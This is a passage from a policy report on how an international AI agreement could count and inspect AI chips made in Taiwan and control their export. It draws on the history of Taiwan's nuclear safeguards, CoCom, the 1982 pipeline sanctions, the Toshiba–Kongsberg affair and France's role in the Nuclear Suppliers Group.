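American ratification would cover TSMC's Arizona plants directly. TSMC expects these plants to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once it has built them all, which will take until around 2030 or later. Until packaging plants open nearby, many chips made in Arizona also have to go to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. For at least the next few years, an agreement that left out Taiwan would miss nearly all new AI chips at the point where they are easiest to count.

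### How nuclear inspections survived 1971

The United States began supplying Taiwan with nuclear technology under a 1955 agreement and at first did the inspections itself. In 1964 the two governments agreed to transfer the inspections to the IAEA. The present three-way agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), replaced the 1964 agreement. The agency's board approved it in February 1971, but the parties did not sign it until 6 December, six weeks after the UN voted to seat Beijing and three days before the board recognised Beijing as China's representative.

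The agreement works through an inventory:

1. The United States and Taiwan tell the IAEA about nuclear material and equipment that arrives from America, normally within two weeks.
2. The IAEA lists these items. It also lists any building that contains them and any plutonium that Taiwan produces with them.
3. Inspectors can demand records and visit the listed items. The United States suspends its own right to inspect them.
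4. Listed items can go to another country only if the IAEA, or a system it accepts, will monitor them there.
5. If Taiwan breaks the rules, the board can demand a remedy and then impose the penalties in the agency's statute.

Any of the three parties can leave with six months' notice, but the IAEA keeps its rights over plutonium already produced until it decides to end them.

At first the inventory covered mainly American supplies. Companies in Canada, France, Germany and elsewhere also wanted to sell to Taiwan, but their governments required inspections and had no agreements of their own that provided for them. The United States let the IAEA list these goods as though they were American, on conditions that Washington set. Taiwan eventually accepted this treatment for everything nuclear on the island. The FDPR similarly applies American law to Taiwanese chips, except that Taiwan agreed to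 the nuclear arrangement.

The arrangement survived a second diplomatic break in 1979, when the United States recognised Beijing. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept existing agreements in force and let Washington make new ones through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nominally private body. The institute and its Taiwanese counterpart signed a new nuclear agreement in December 2013, which took effect in June 2014.

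That agreement is stricter than most treaties. Taiwan must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities and may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Nobody may make or import nuclear material or equipment there without the written consent of both sides. If the IAEA stops inspecting, American personnel can enter the sites, take measurements and install monitoring devices. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, but its main controls continue as long as the material remains in Taiwan.

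Taiwan also accepted the IAEA's additional protocol in 1998, by an exchange of letters. Inspectors now make routine and unannounced visits, according to *IAEA*, published by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The visits have continued since Taiwan closed its last power reactor in May 2025.

### Taiwan's weapons programme

Taiwan worked towards a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In 1972 the CIA judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test one. Its Canadian research reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, according to the declassified record in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007).

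Taiwan repeatedly promised to stop, but American officials kept finding new reasons for suspicion for the rest of the decade. In 1973 Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel. It dropped that plan after an American team visited, but by 1976 it was negotiating with European suppliers again. In early 1977 inspectors found an unmonitored exit from the research reactor's fuel pond, through which technicians could have removed fuel. The United States then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and redirect its research. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in. The following year, after another American protest, he complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

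Even this did not end the programme. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered Taiwan's nuclear institute to be able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. Taiwan was secretly building another plant to extract plutonium. The United States learned a great deal about the programme from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, who left for America in January 1988. It then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor and fill the secret plant with concrete.

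American nuclear fuel was an important part of the pressure on Taiwan. Nuclear power supplied about half of Taiwan's electricity in the mid-1980s, and the reactors needed enriched uranium that Taiwan could not make. A 1978 law let the president suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its commitments. According to Lu and Chen (2016), President Carter warned that Washington might stop supporting export licences for Taiwan's power programme. But *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) puts more weight on Taiwan's dependence on the United States for its security. Burr also thinks secrecy helped, because Chiang could give way without defending the decision in public.

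The record gives some support for a chip arrangement, since Taiwan accepted intrusive inspections and gave up a major military project despite being outside the UN. But the effort required counts against such an arrangement, since it took about fifteen years, several American inspection teams and at least one informant to deal with an industry much smaller than TSMC's.

The United States would also find it harder to pressure Taiwan over chips. It could refuse to sell Taiwan uranium with little harm to itself, but if it cut TSMC off from American tools, it would soon run short of AI chips. Taiwan still needs American weapons and support against China, and US threats to withhold those would be more credible than a threat to close TSMC. Taiwan is also a democracy now, so opposition parties could campaign against secret promises like Chiang's.

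### A chip version of the nuclear arrangement

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the principles of their agreement and accept routine and challenge inspections, with the IAEA arrangement as the model. The Republic of China ratified the NPT before it lost its UN seat, and the United States still regards Taiwan as bound by it, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. Taiwan would have no such earlier commitment to an AI agreement.

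However, the inventory system would suit chips well. Suppose the agreement's technical body listed the American machines at a TSMC plant. The plant and every AI chip it made would then be listed too. Taiwan could agree to treat Dutch and Japanese machines as American for this purpose, so replacing the American machines would not take a plant off the list. TSMC could send listed chips only to places the technical body monitored. Inspectors would compare the wafers entering the plant with the finished and scrapped chips leaving it, and each chip would stay in the records until it reached a declared data centre.

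This would be a better substitute for ratification than US export rules alone, because it would cover counting and access as well as exports, and the findings would go to an international body. It could also protect TSMC's supply of tools from the MIRI draft's limits on sales to non-parties, if it stated that Taiwan counts as a party for trade purposes.

The draft's Executive Council acts by consensus, so Beijing could block any arrangement with Taiwan. Beijing had no such veto in 1971, because it was not yet in the IAEA. The draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at a data centre and approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A Taiwanese government would find it very hard to accept Chinese officials deciding what its companies may compute. Inspectors from other countries could do this job in Taiwan instead.

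### Customs territories and fishing entities

Taiwan has also joined some organisations as something other than a state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" that controls its own trade relations, and Taiwan joined under this provision in January 2002, three weeks after China. It has the same rights and duties as other members, including the right to bring disputes. An AI agreement could copy this wording, though a trade status is an odd basis for inspecting data centres.

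Fisheries law offers a closer match. The western and central Pacific tuna convention lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules by sending a written statement. Taiwan did so because it has one of the largest tuna fleets in the region, and catch limits would have had little effect without it. It takes part in decisions alongside China and the United States, must go to binding arbitration if another member requests it, and can leave with a year's notice. Drafters could add a similar annex to an AI agreement for a "chip-producing entity". Taiwan would then have legal obligations to all the parties, not just to the United States.

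A unilateral declaration would be quicker. Taiwan's parliament ratified the human rights covenants in 2009 and made them part of domestic law, and since 2013 the government has invited foreign experts to review how well it complies. Taiwan could likewise write an AI agreement into domestic law and invite inspectors. But a later government could withdraw the invitation, and the other parties would have no clear legal claim against it.

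These routes depend to different degrees on Beijing's goodwill. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but it has not been invited since a government that Beijing distrusts took office. It has kept its place in the WTO and the tuna commission, where its rights are written into the rules. An AI agreement should therefore avoid giving Taiwan a status that needs regular renewal.

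### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan can enforce export controls without joining the groups that set them. Kassenova (2011), in *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, found that Taiwan had copied the control lists of all four export control groups into its own law, though it belonged to none of them. It could also require a licence for an unlisted item that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Kassenova attributed this to American pressure and to Taiwan's wish to take part in international affairs as far as its status allows.

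Enforcement was weaker. Kassenova describes a company that made 14 illegal shipments to North Korea, for which those responsible received only minimum, suspended sentences. Controls on technology sent electronically and on goods passing through Taiwan's ports were also poor. The government has since tightened some of its laws. A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act, for example, allows up to twelve years in prison for taking core technologies to China.

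In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted foreign organisations, along with about 600 others from China, Iran, Russia and elsewhere. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply controlled goods to any of them. The decision changed little for TSMC, which had stopped selling to Huawei in 2020 because of the FDPR. It mattered more for Taiwan's many smaller suppliers of materials, parts and plant construction, which BIS would struggle to monitor from Washington. Taiwanese prosecutors cannot enforce American law, but they can now prosecute companies under Taiwanese law for supplying these goods without that permission.

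The listing came seven months after the United States ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to China, which suggests that Washington had some influence. But Taiwan has its own reason to keep these chips from Huawei and SMIC, since China might use them in weapons against it. An AI agreement might also require Taiwan to restrict sales to Saudi Arabia or India if they did not join, and Taiwan has no comparable reason to do that.

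### What US rules can do in Taiwan

American export rules avoid the problem of Taiwan's status because BIS gives its orders to TSMC, a company, and does not need to decide whether Taiwan is a state. If negotiations over Taiwan's participation dragged on, the FDPR could keep TSMC's exports within the agreement's limits in the meantime.

BIS would need Taipei's help for almost everything else. It could ask TSMC for production figures, but only Taiwanese authorities could search the company's offices to check them. As in South Korea, BIS could not admit international inspectors or limit what companies make and run at home. In 2025 Nvidia and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a computing centre in Taiwan with 10,000 Blackwell chips. Even if each chip ran only as fast as an H100, the centre could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day.

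Taiwan might agree to help more readily than South Korea. It depends more heavily on the United States, has hosted foreign nuclear inspectors for decades and rarely gets the chance to join an important international agreement. TSMC could be more reluctant than the government because its customers compete with one another and trust it with their designs. Inspectors would therefore need to count chips without seeing the circuits.

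### How Beijing might respond

Beijing would probably dislike an arrangement that left TSMC under American control. It already objects to the rules that keep TSMC's best chips out of China. Under an AI agreement, it would also worry that Washington might let TSMC make undeclared chips for an American project. Chinese officials could not rule this out from American reports alone, so they would have a strong interest in an independent count of the chips made at TSMC's plants.

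This gives China a reason to accept a separate arrangement for Taiwan, as it has with nuclear inspections. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and has let inspections in Taiwan continue, presumably because it did not want a nuclear-armed Taiwan. It also helps that an IAEA safeguards report with data to June 2025 lists the island in a footnote as "Taiwan, China". According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the United States and China shared some information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations".

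Chips are harder, because Beijing would want access to TSMC's output as well as limits on it. It might demand chip sales to China in return for its approval, or a text that describes Taiwan as accepting inspections with Beijing's permission. Taipei would almost certainly reject the second condition.

The safest solution may be to say nothing about sovereignty. The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart could sign an agreement on chip production, and Taiwan could admit the technical body's inspectors through an exchange of letters, as it did with the IAEA in 1998. Beijing would not have to sign either document, though it would have to let the technical body send its letter.

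## CoCom, 1949–1994: export control without a treaty

For 44 years, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on the Soviet bloc and China without a treaty, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The Netherlands was a founding member, and Japan joined within a few years. CoCom is probably the best historical evidence that producer states will restrict their exports for decades without ratifying anything, but it is much weaker evidence that American pressure made them do so.

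### How the committee worked

CoCom's founders settled its structure in November 1949, and the committee began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. Members had no legal duty to attend or to follow CoCom's decisions, and they kept its work secret.

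CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which included computers, machine tools and other goods with both civilian and military uses. The industrial list had three parts: embargoed goods, goods that members could sell in limited quantities, and goods whose sale they only had to monitor and report.

A CoCom member could ask for an exception to the embargo. In 1975, for example, the Netherlands could have asked for one if a Dutch company had wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish steelworks.

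1. The company applied to the Dutch government, which sent the request to Paris if it favoured the sale.
2. The other members had 18 days to reply, though they often took longer. One objection was enough to block the request.
3. If nobody objected, the Dutch government could issue a licence under Dutch law.
4. If somebody did object, the Dutch government could still approve the sale by citing its national interest. Members did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first thirty years.

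CoCom could not punish a member that broke its rules, and only national courts could punish a company. But members rarely had to choose between following the rules and making a sale, because CoCom approved most requests. In 1977 it considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases.

American companies were also the largest source of requests, with about two-fifths of the total from 1974 to 1977. Allies suspected the United States of using the rules to help its own industry, especially since American officials were the slowest to answer other countries' requests. The Office of Technology Assessment found no proof of this and thought the delays more likely came from the cumbersome American review process.

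### American aid and the Battle Act

The United States had great economic leverage over Western Europe when CoCom began. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, mostly through the Marshall Plan. Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe that year was about $1.8 billion.

Congress explicitly threatened to cut off this aid in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act. The Senate passed it 55 to 16, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. A country that knowingly let arms or nuclear materials go to the Soviet bloc would lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The same penalty applied to other strategic goods, but in those cases the president could continue the aid if stopping it would harm American security.

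President Truman reported to Congress that Britain, France and Italy had shipped $2.5 million of embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, including ball bearings and machine tools, which they had promised before the embargo took effect (Truman Library, 1952). He did not apply the penalty and continued their aid, as he had for the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark after earlier shipments. He argued that cutting off aid would put a $25 billion investment in Western defence at risk.

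No president cut off aid under the Battle Act before a new law replaced it in 1979. Presidents could cite exceptions granted in CoCom as a reason to continue aid. The threat of a cutoff may still have had some effect. When the United States asked Western European governments to freeze shipments they had already promised, the governments cancelled about a quarter of them.

The penalty was too severe to use against countries the United States needed, much as a denial order against ASML would be today. Aid had also fallen to $2 billion by 1955, less than Western Europe's $2.5 billion trade with the East. CoCom nonetheless lasted until 1994.

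### Licences to re-export American goods

The United States kept another form of leverage after the aid declined. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), since the early 1950s contracts to sell or license American technology abroad had required the buyer to follow US rules when reselling the technology or products made with it. A French company that bought a controlled American component therefore needed a second American licence to send it to Moscow. French companies used a lot of American technology, so the requirement affected many of their sales.

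West Germany also depended on the United States for its nuclear fuel. In the 1970s a German company planned to build a nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain objected in CoCom. The German government feared that Washington might stop supplying enriched uranium. In 1976 it announced the end of the project, officially because of a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin, though the American objections may have been the real reason.

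Leverage over one ally was not enough when others could supply the same goods. In 1962 the United States used NATO to seek an embargo on large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, because it expected Britain to block the measure in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, repeats the American diplomat George Ball's story that the Soviet ambassador later thanked him for the embargo.

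### Shorter lists and the end of stricter rules for China

CoCom's embargo list grew quickly during the Korean War, and after the war Britain and other European members pressed for a shorter one. They got much of what they wanted in July 1954, when the British trade minister, Peter Thorneycroft, announced a unanimous agreement to cut the list by about a third. The separate list of goods under quantity limits would shrink from 90 items to 20, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard 1954). In return, members that had let goods pass freely through their territory agreed to control that transit.

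The table shows the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for the embargo list. They are only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was, because one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of machines.

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The 1954 cuts did not apply to China, for which members had adopted stricter rules during the Korean War. Britain wanted to end the difference. In December 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, against acting alone. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he predicted "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure" if Britain did.

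Britain held off, but members began to weaken the rules through exceptions. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (Kalijarvi, 1957) puts exceptions for embargoed goods going to China at $3 million in 1954 and more than $79 million in 1956. In May 1957 the United States accepted a compromise that would have kept some of the differential controls. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) reports that Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it.

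On 30 May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. The Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, expected most other members to follow, according to Hansard (1957). The stricter rules for China ended that year, but CoCom survived. A few days after Britain's announcement, President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in keeping the difference, although the United States maintained its own total embargo on China. Macmillan wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that the disagreement had not "stirred up much trouble" in Congress or the press.

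### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1982

The worst dispute began after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American companies from supplying equipment for its oil and gas industry. This threatened a planned 3,500-mile pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were building the turbines to drive its compressors and needed rotors from the American company General Electric.

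Some rotors had already reached Europe, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make more. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the embargo to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to equipment that foreign companies made with licensed American technology. The extension applied even to contracts signed before the embargo. This was a broad foreign direct product rule. Apart from this case, the rule mostly drew little attention before 2020.

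European governments had a lot to lose. Perlow puts the Italian company Nuovo Pignone's contract at $700 million and that of Britain's John Brown at $104 million. More than 1,000 jobs were at stake at AEG-Kanis in West Germany. Unemployment in Clydebank, John Brown's Scottish base, was already close to 20%. European ministers argued that the United States had no right to apply its law in this way, and the European Community (1982) formally protested in August. They also resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

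Britain and France then ordered companies to disobey the American rules:

- On 22 July the French government said that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts.
- On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies, including John Brown, to comply with the embargo. He did so under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, according to Hansard (1982).
- On 23 August the French government ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to finish and deliver its compressors. Three days later a ship took them on board under the supervision of French police.

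The US Commerce Department responded the same afternoon by cutting Dresser-France off from all American goods and technology. It soon issued similar orders against other companies that shipped equipment. But American officials worried that a complete cut-off could ruin John Brown, which was in financial trouble, and embarrass Prime Minister Thatcher. Reagan therefore limited the orders to oil and gas equipment and technology. Even so, the Commerce Secretary estimated that Dresser-France, John Brown and two other companies would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years, and that American companies would lose about $600 million.

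Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to:

- sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources;
- strengthen controls on strategic goods;
- monitor financial relations with the Soviet Union and work towards common rules on export credit.

These gains were modest because the existing pipeline contracts could go ahead. According to the Reagan Library, a reporter at the White House that day told Reagan that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing", and Reagan denied it. Hours after the address, the French government said it was "not a party" to the agreement. It had always insisted that the United States lift the sanctions without getting anything in return.

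The talks on export controls may have been more useful than the sanctions. CoCom tightened its controls in the following years, though it had begun to do so before the dispute. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States had persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the US National Academies.

For an AI agreement, the main risk is that an ally's government orders its companies to disobey US export rules. The French compressors shipped only ten weeks after Reagan extended the embargo. The Netherlands could not force an American company to supply ASML with new light sources, so the United States has more leverage over ASML than it had over companies whose rotors were already in Europe. But a company with enough parts in stock could complete many sales before it ran short, especially if its government required it to.

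### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Allied governments openly defied the United States in the pipeline dispute, whereas the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair involved two companies that deceived their own governments. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. A Leningrad shipyard received them between 1982 and 1984. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls for some of the machines through its trading subsidiary.

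CoCom had embargoed milling machines this advanced, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler model it could export freely. Kongsberg also misled the Norwegian authorities about the numerical controllers it supplied for the machines. In late 1985 a former manager at a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported the sale in a letter to CoCom in Paris. The Japanese government questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after the United States had pressed the case and evidence had come from Norway.

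The machines' military effect is uncertain. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, had told Moscow how easily the United States could track them. But Congress was furious, and several members smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both Toshiba and Kongsberg. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day.

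The final sanctions, which became law in August 1988, were milder:

| Company | US sanction for three years |
|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary | No imports into the United States and no US government contracts |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | No US government contracts, with exceptions |

American electronics companies that depended on Toshiba's parts successfully lobbied against a general import ban. Similar lobbying could defeat any plan to punish Samsung or SK Hynix, on which American companies depend even more.

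Japan and Norway had tightened their laws by then. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports that threaten international security from three years to five, and the maximum export ban for offenders from one year to three. It also hired more licensing staff. In December 1987 Norway passed a new export control law that covered services and technology as well as goods and allowed prison sentences of up to five years.

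American pressure was more successful here than in the pipeline dispute, partly because it supported rules that Japan and Norway had already accepted. The 1988 law also provided for future sanctions against foreign companies that broke their own country's CoCom controls and seriously harmed Western security. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, barring companies from the American market if they broke their own country's version of the agreement's export rules. Allied governments would probably accept this more readily than the FDPR. But the law would not cover companies in countries that had not adopted such rules, and sanctions could be slow, as they were in this case, when more than five years passed between the first delivery to Leningrad and the American sanctions.

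### Why members stayed

Historians disagree about how far the United States forced its allies into the embargo. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, writing in the 1960s, emphasised the American threat to cut off aid. Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, puts more weight on American leadership and on what the allies wanted.

Aid may explain why some governments joined, but not why they stayed for decades after it had shrunk. US coercion worked on West Germany over steel pipe, but failed with Britain over trade with China and with Western Europe over the gas pipeline. Re-export licences gave the United States continuing influence over products with American content, but many products had none.

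A shared fear of the Soviet Union explains more of the allies' cooperation. German, French and Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would have restricted military exports even without CoCom. According to the National Academies, support for controls on civilian technology with military uses was eroding by 1991 as the Soviet threat faded. Members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

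Agreement on which computers and machine tools to control depended on more than fear. A fairly short list of these goods and frequent exceptions limited what members gave up by belonging. Each government also had a veto, so the United States could not add goods to the common list without every member's consent. Some governments even found the list useful. Japan, for example, could cite CoCom's rules to refuse a Chinese request for sensitive machinery.

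Secrecy also helped CoCom. German officials thought it would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would have to defend the embargo in public. France was reluctant to acknowledge it, and Italy's Communist party won almost a third of the vote.

This evidence suggests that CoCom held together because its members consented to modest controls against a shared threat, and that American pressure had mostly marginal effects. That is more encouraging for Belfield's narrow agreement than for the much broader MIRI draft. Neither agreement could be as secret as CoCom if China had to be able to verify Dutch and Japanese compliance.

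### Pax Silica and proposals for a successor

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's individual sales. In the 2022 essay "COCOM's Daughter?", Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a new, stronger export control group of technologically advanced democracies. It would cover threats that the existing groups do not, including China's use of civilian technology for military purposes.

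Such a group could move faster than Wassenaar because Russia would not be a member. But its members would need broader laws. European governments objected in the 1970s that they had no authority to control know-how separately from equipment, and CSIS found a similar gap in allies' legal powers over services almost half a century later. The Dutch government would also have to accept common rules it might not have chosen, though a veto would give it more say than the MATCH Act does.

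Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the Netherlands joined while lobbying against the MATCH Act, is not yet such a group. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a declaration signed by Japan, South Korea, Britain and several other countries. They promised to cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding and has no common control list, procedure for exceptions or veto over another member's exports.

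Pax Silica brings most of the important producer states together, and its informality helps Taiwan, which took part in the first meeting as a guest. Members could add a control list later without writing a treaty, but they would first have to agree on the list's purpose. A list meant to preserve their lead over China would be very different from one meant to enforce an agreement with China.

### No limits on members' own programmes

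CoCom restricted its members' sales to their adversaries but put no limits on what members built for themselves. A Dutch company could buy any number of embargoed computers and run any program on them. Britain and France developed nuclear weapons while they were members. CoCom's purpose was to keep the West ahead, so it did not need inspectors in their laboratories and had none.

Under the MIRI draft, members would have to give up some of that lead. South Korea would have to limit its own data centres and chip plants as well as its exports, and its companies could not make up for lost sales abroad by selling more chips at home. A government that accepted CoCom's rules because they weakened an enemy might refuse similar rules that also restrained its own industry. CoCom's long life therefore supports only the weak claim, about exports.

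CoCom's unanimity rule let the United States block a Dutch sale to Moscow, and the Soviet Union, which was not a member, had no say. If China joined an AI agreement with the same rule, it could block a Dutch sale to India or an American one to Saudi Arabia.

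## France in the Nuclear Suppliers Group before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

For nuclear technology, France was roughly a case of a major supplier following a treaty's export rules without joining the treaty. It refused to sign the NPT in 1968, helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and joined the treaty only in 1992. CoCom offers no such case because it supported no treaty.

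### A promise instead of a signature, 1968

The NPT recognises the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-armed and requires all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so it could have joined as one of the five, but it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty on 12 June 1968. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), France's delegate, Armand Bérard, said that the real issue was nuclear disarmament and that France would not sign the treaty. But he promised that France would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it".

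That promise mattered most for exports, and nobody could enforce it. Under the NPT, members may sell nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA inspects what they sell. From 1971 a committee of exporters worked out a common list of such equipment, but France did not take part. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that American officials feared other suppliers would ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them.

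### France's conditions for attending

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then began arranging a secret meeting of the main nuclear suppliers in London. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to come. West Germany would come only if France did, and American officials expected Japan to set the same condition.

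French officials did not want to join what looked like a cartel against poorer countries, or to find themselves outvoted in it. Before the first meeting, on 25 April 1975, Kissinger accepted three conditions in writing:

1. The group would decide by consensus.
2. Its decisions would not affect contracts that suppliers had already signed.
3. Its meetings would be informal and confidential.

These conditions weakened the rules from the start. The 1975 *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, two White House officials, described an American draft whose safeguards (IAEA inspections and accounting) went only as far as they thought France would accept.

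The main dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear industry the IAEA should inspect. Canada wanted "full-scope safeguards", under which a country could import a reactor only if it opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. France was willing to require inspection only of the imported items and the material they produced. It argued that the Canadian rule would impose the NPT's obligations on countries that had not joined. Kissinger did not want France to drop out over this, and Canada gave way.

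The seven governments finished their guidelines in November 1975. They agreed to make buyers promise not to build nuclear explosives, to require IAEA inspection of listed exports, and to show "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology. Each government applied the guidelines through its own policy rather than under a treaty. The IAEA published them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, partly to answer complaints about a secret cartel.

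### South Korea's reprocessing plant

The group's first test, a French deal to supply South Korea with a reprocessing plant, was already under way. In October 1974 France's Atomic Energy Commission had agreed to provide reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea signed a contract for the plant with the French company SGN on 12 April 1975, according to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024).

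American officials believed that President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb. They calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). South Korea ratified the NPT that same month, but the treaty allows reprocessing under inspection, and the IAEA approved an inspection agreement for the plant in September. South Korea did not formally suspend its weapons programme until December 1976 (Carnegie Endowment 2017).

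The United States put most of its pressure on the buyer, South Korea. It secured a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors, and officials proposed warning South Korea that it would lose $249 million in American credits for its next reactor. Canada delayed its own reactor sale. South Korea at first refused to cancel the purchase, complaining that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France without American objections.

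France had told American officials that it would not object if South Korea cancelled the contract and compensated the French company, SGN. Meanwhile President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing held back his final approval. In December 1975 SGN told the Koreans that Giscard doubted their peaceful intentions, and in January 1976 they cancelled the contract. American diplomats had explained that they were not trying to keep French companies out of the Korean market for ordinary reactors, and France later sold South Korea two of them.

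### Pakistan's reprocessing plant

Pakistan had signed a contract with SGN in late 1974 for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. Unlike South Korea, Pakistan was outside the NPT. In March 1976 France, Pakistan and the IAEA agreed on inspections of the plant, and the French foreign minister wrote to Kissinger that the sale was consistent with the London principles, according to *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). He had a good case, since the principles called only for restraint in such sales and did not apply to earlier contracts.

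Kissinger visited France and Pakistan in August 1976 to argue against the sale of a French reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Prime Minister Jacques Chirac, who led the Gaullists in Giscard's government, publicly refused to discuss the sale with the United States. Chirac resigned later that month for other reasons, and Giscard set up a council to supervise nuclear exports. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *French nuclear decision* (1976), reported that France would guarantee fuel for the reactors it sold, so that buyers would not need such plants, but that the Pakistani contract would apparently stand.

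According to *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), a summary of British government papers, France was willing by early 1977 to cancel that contract too, but Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its March election. France then proposed a modified plant that would not produce pure plutonium, but Pakistan rejected the proposal. France withdrew in the summer of 1978. The United States wanted France to announce the withdrawal, but a French official refused because he feared controversy at home, according to the State Department's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978).

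By most accounts, SGN had already handed over most of the plant's drawings before the cancellation, and Pakistan was looking for another supplier. Pakistan was also working on a different route to a bomb, enriching uranium in centrifuges. Some of the centrifuge equipment it bought in Europe also had ordinary industrial uses, and the guidelines did not cover such goods. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

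### American pressure and French policy

American pressure had more effect on South Korea than on France. South Korea depended on the United States for troops, reactors and loans. But Choi and Lee think it gave up the plant only when it realised that Giscard would not approve it, so French policy mattered as well.

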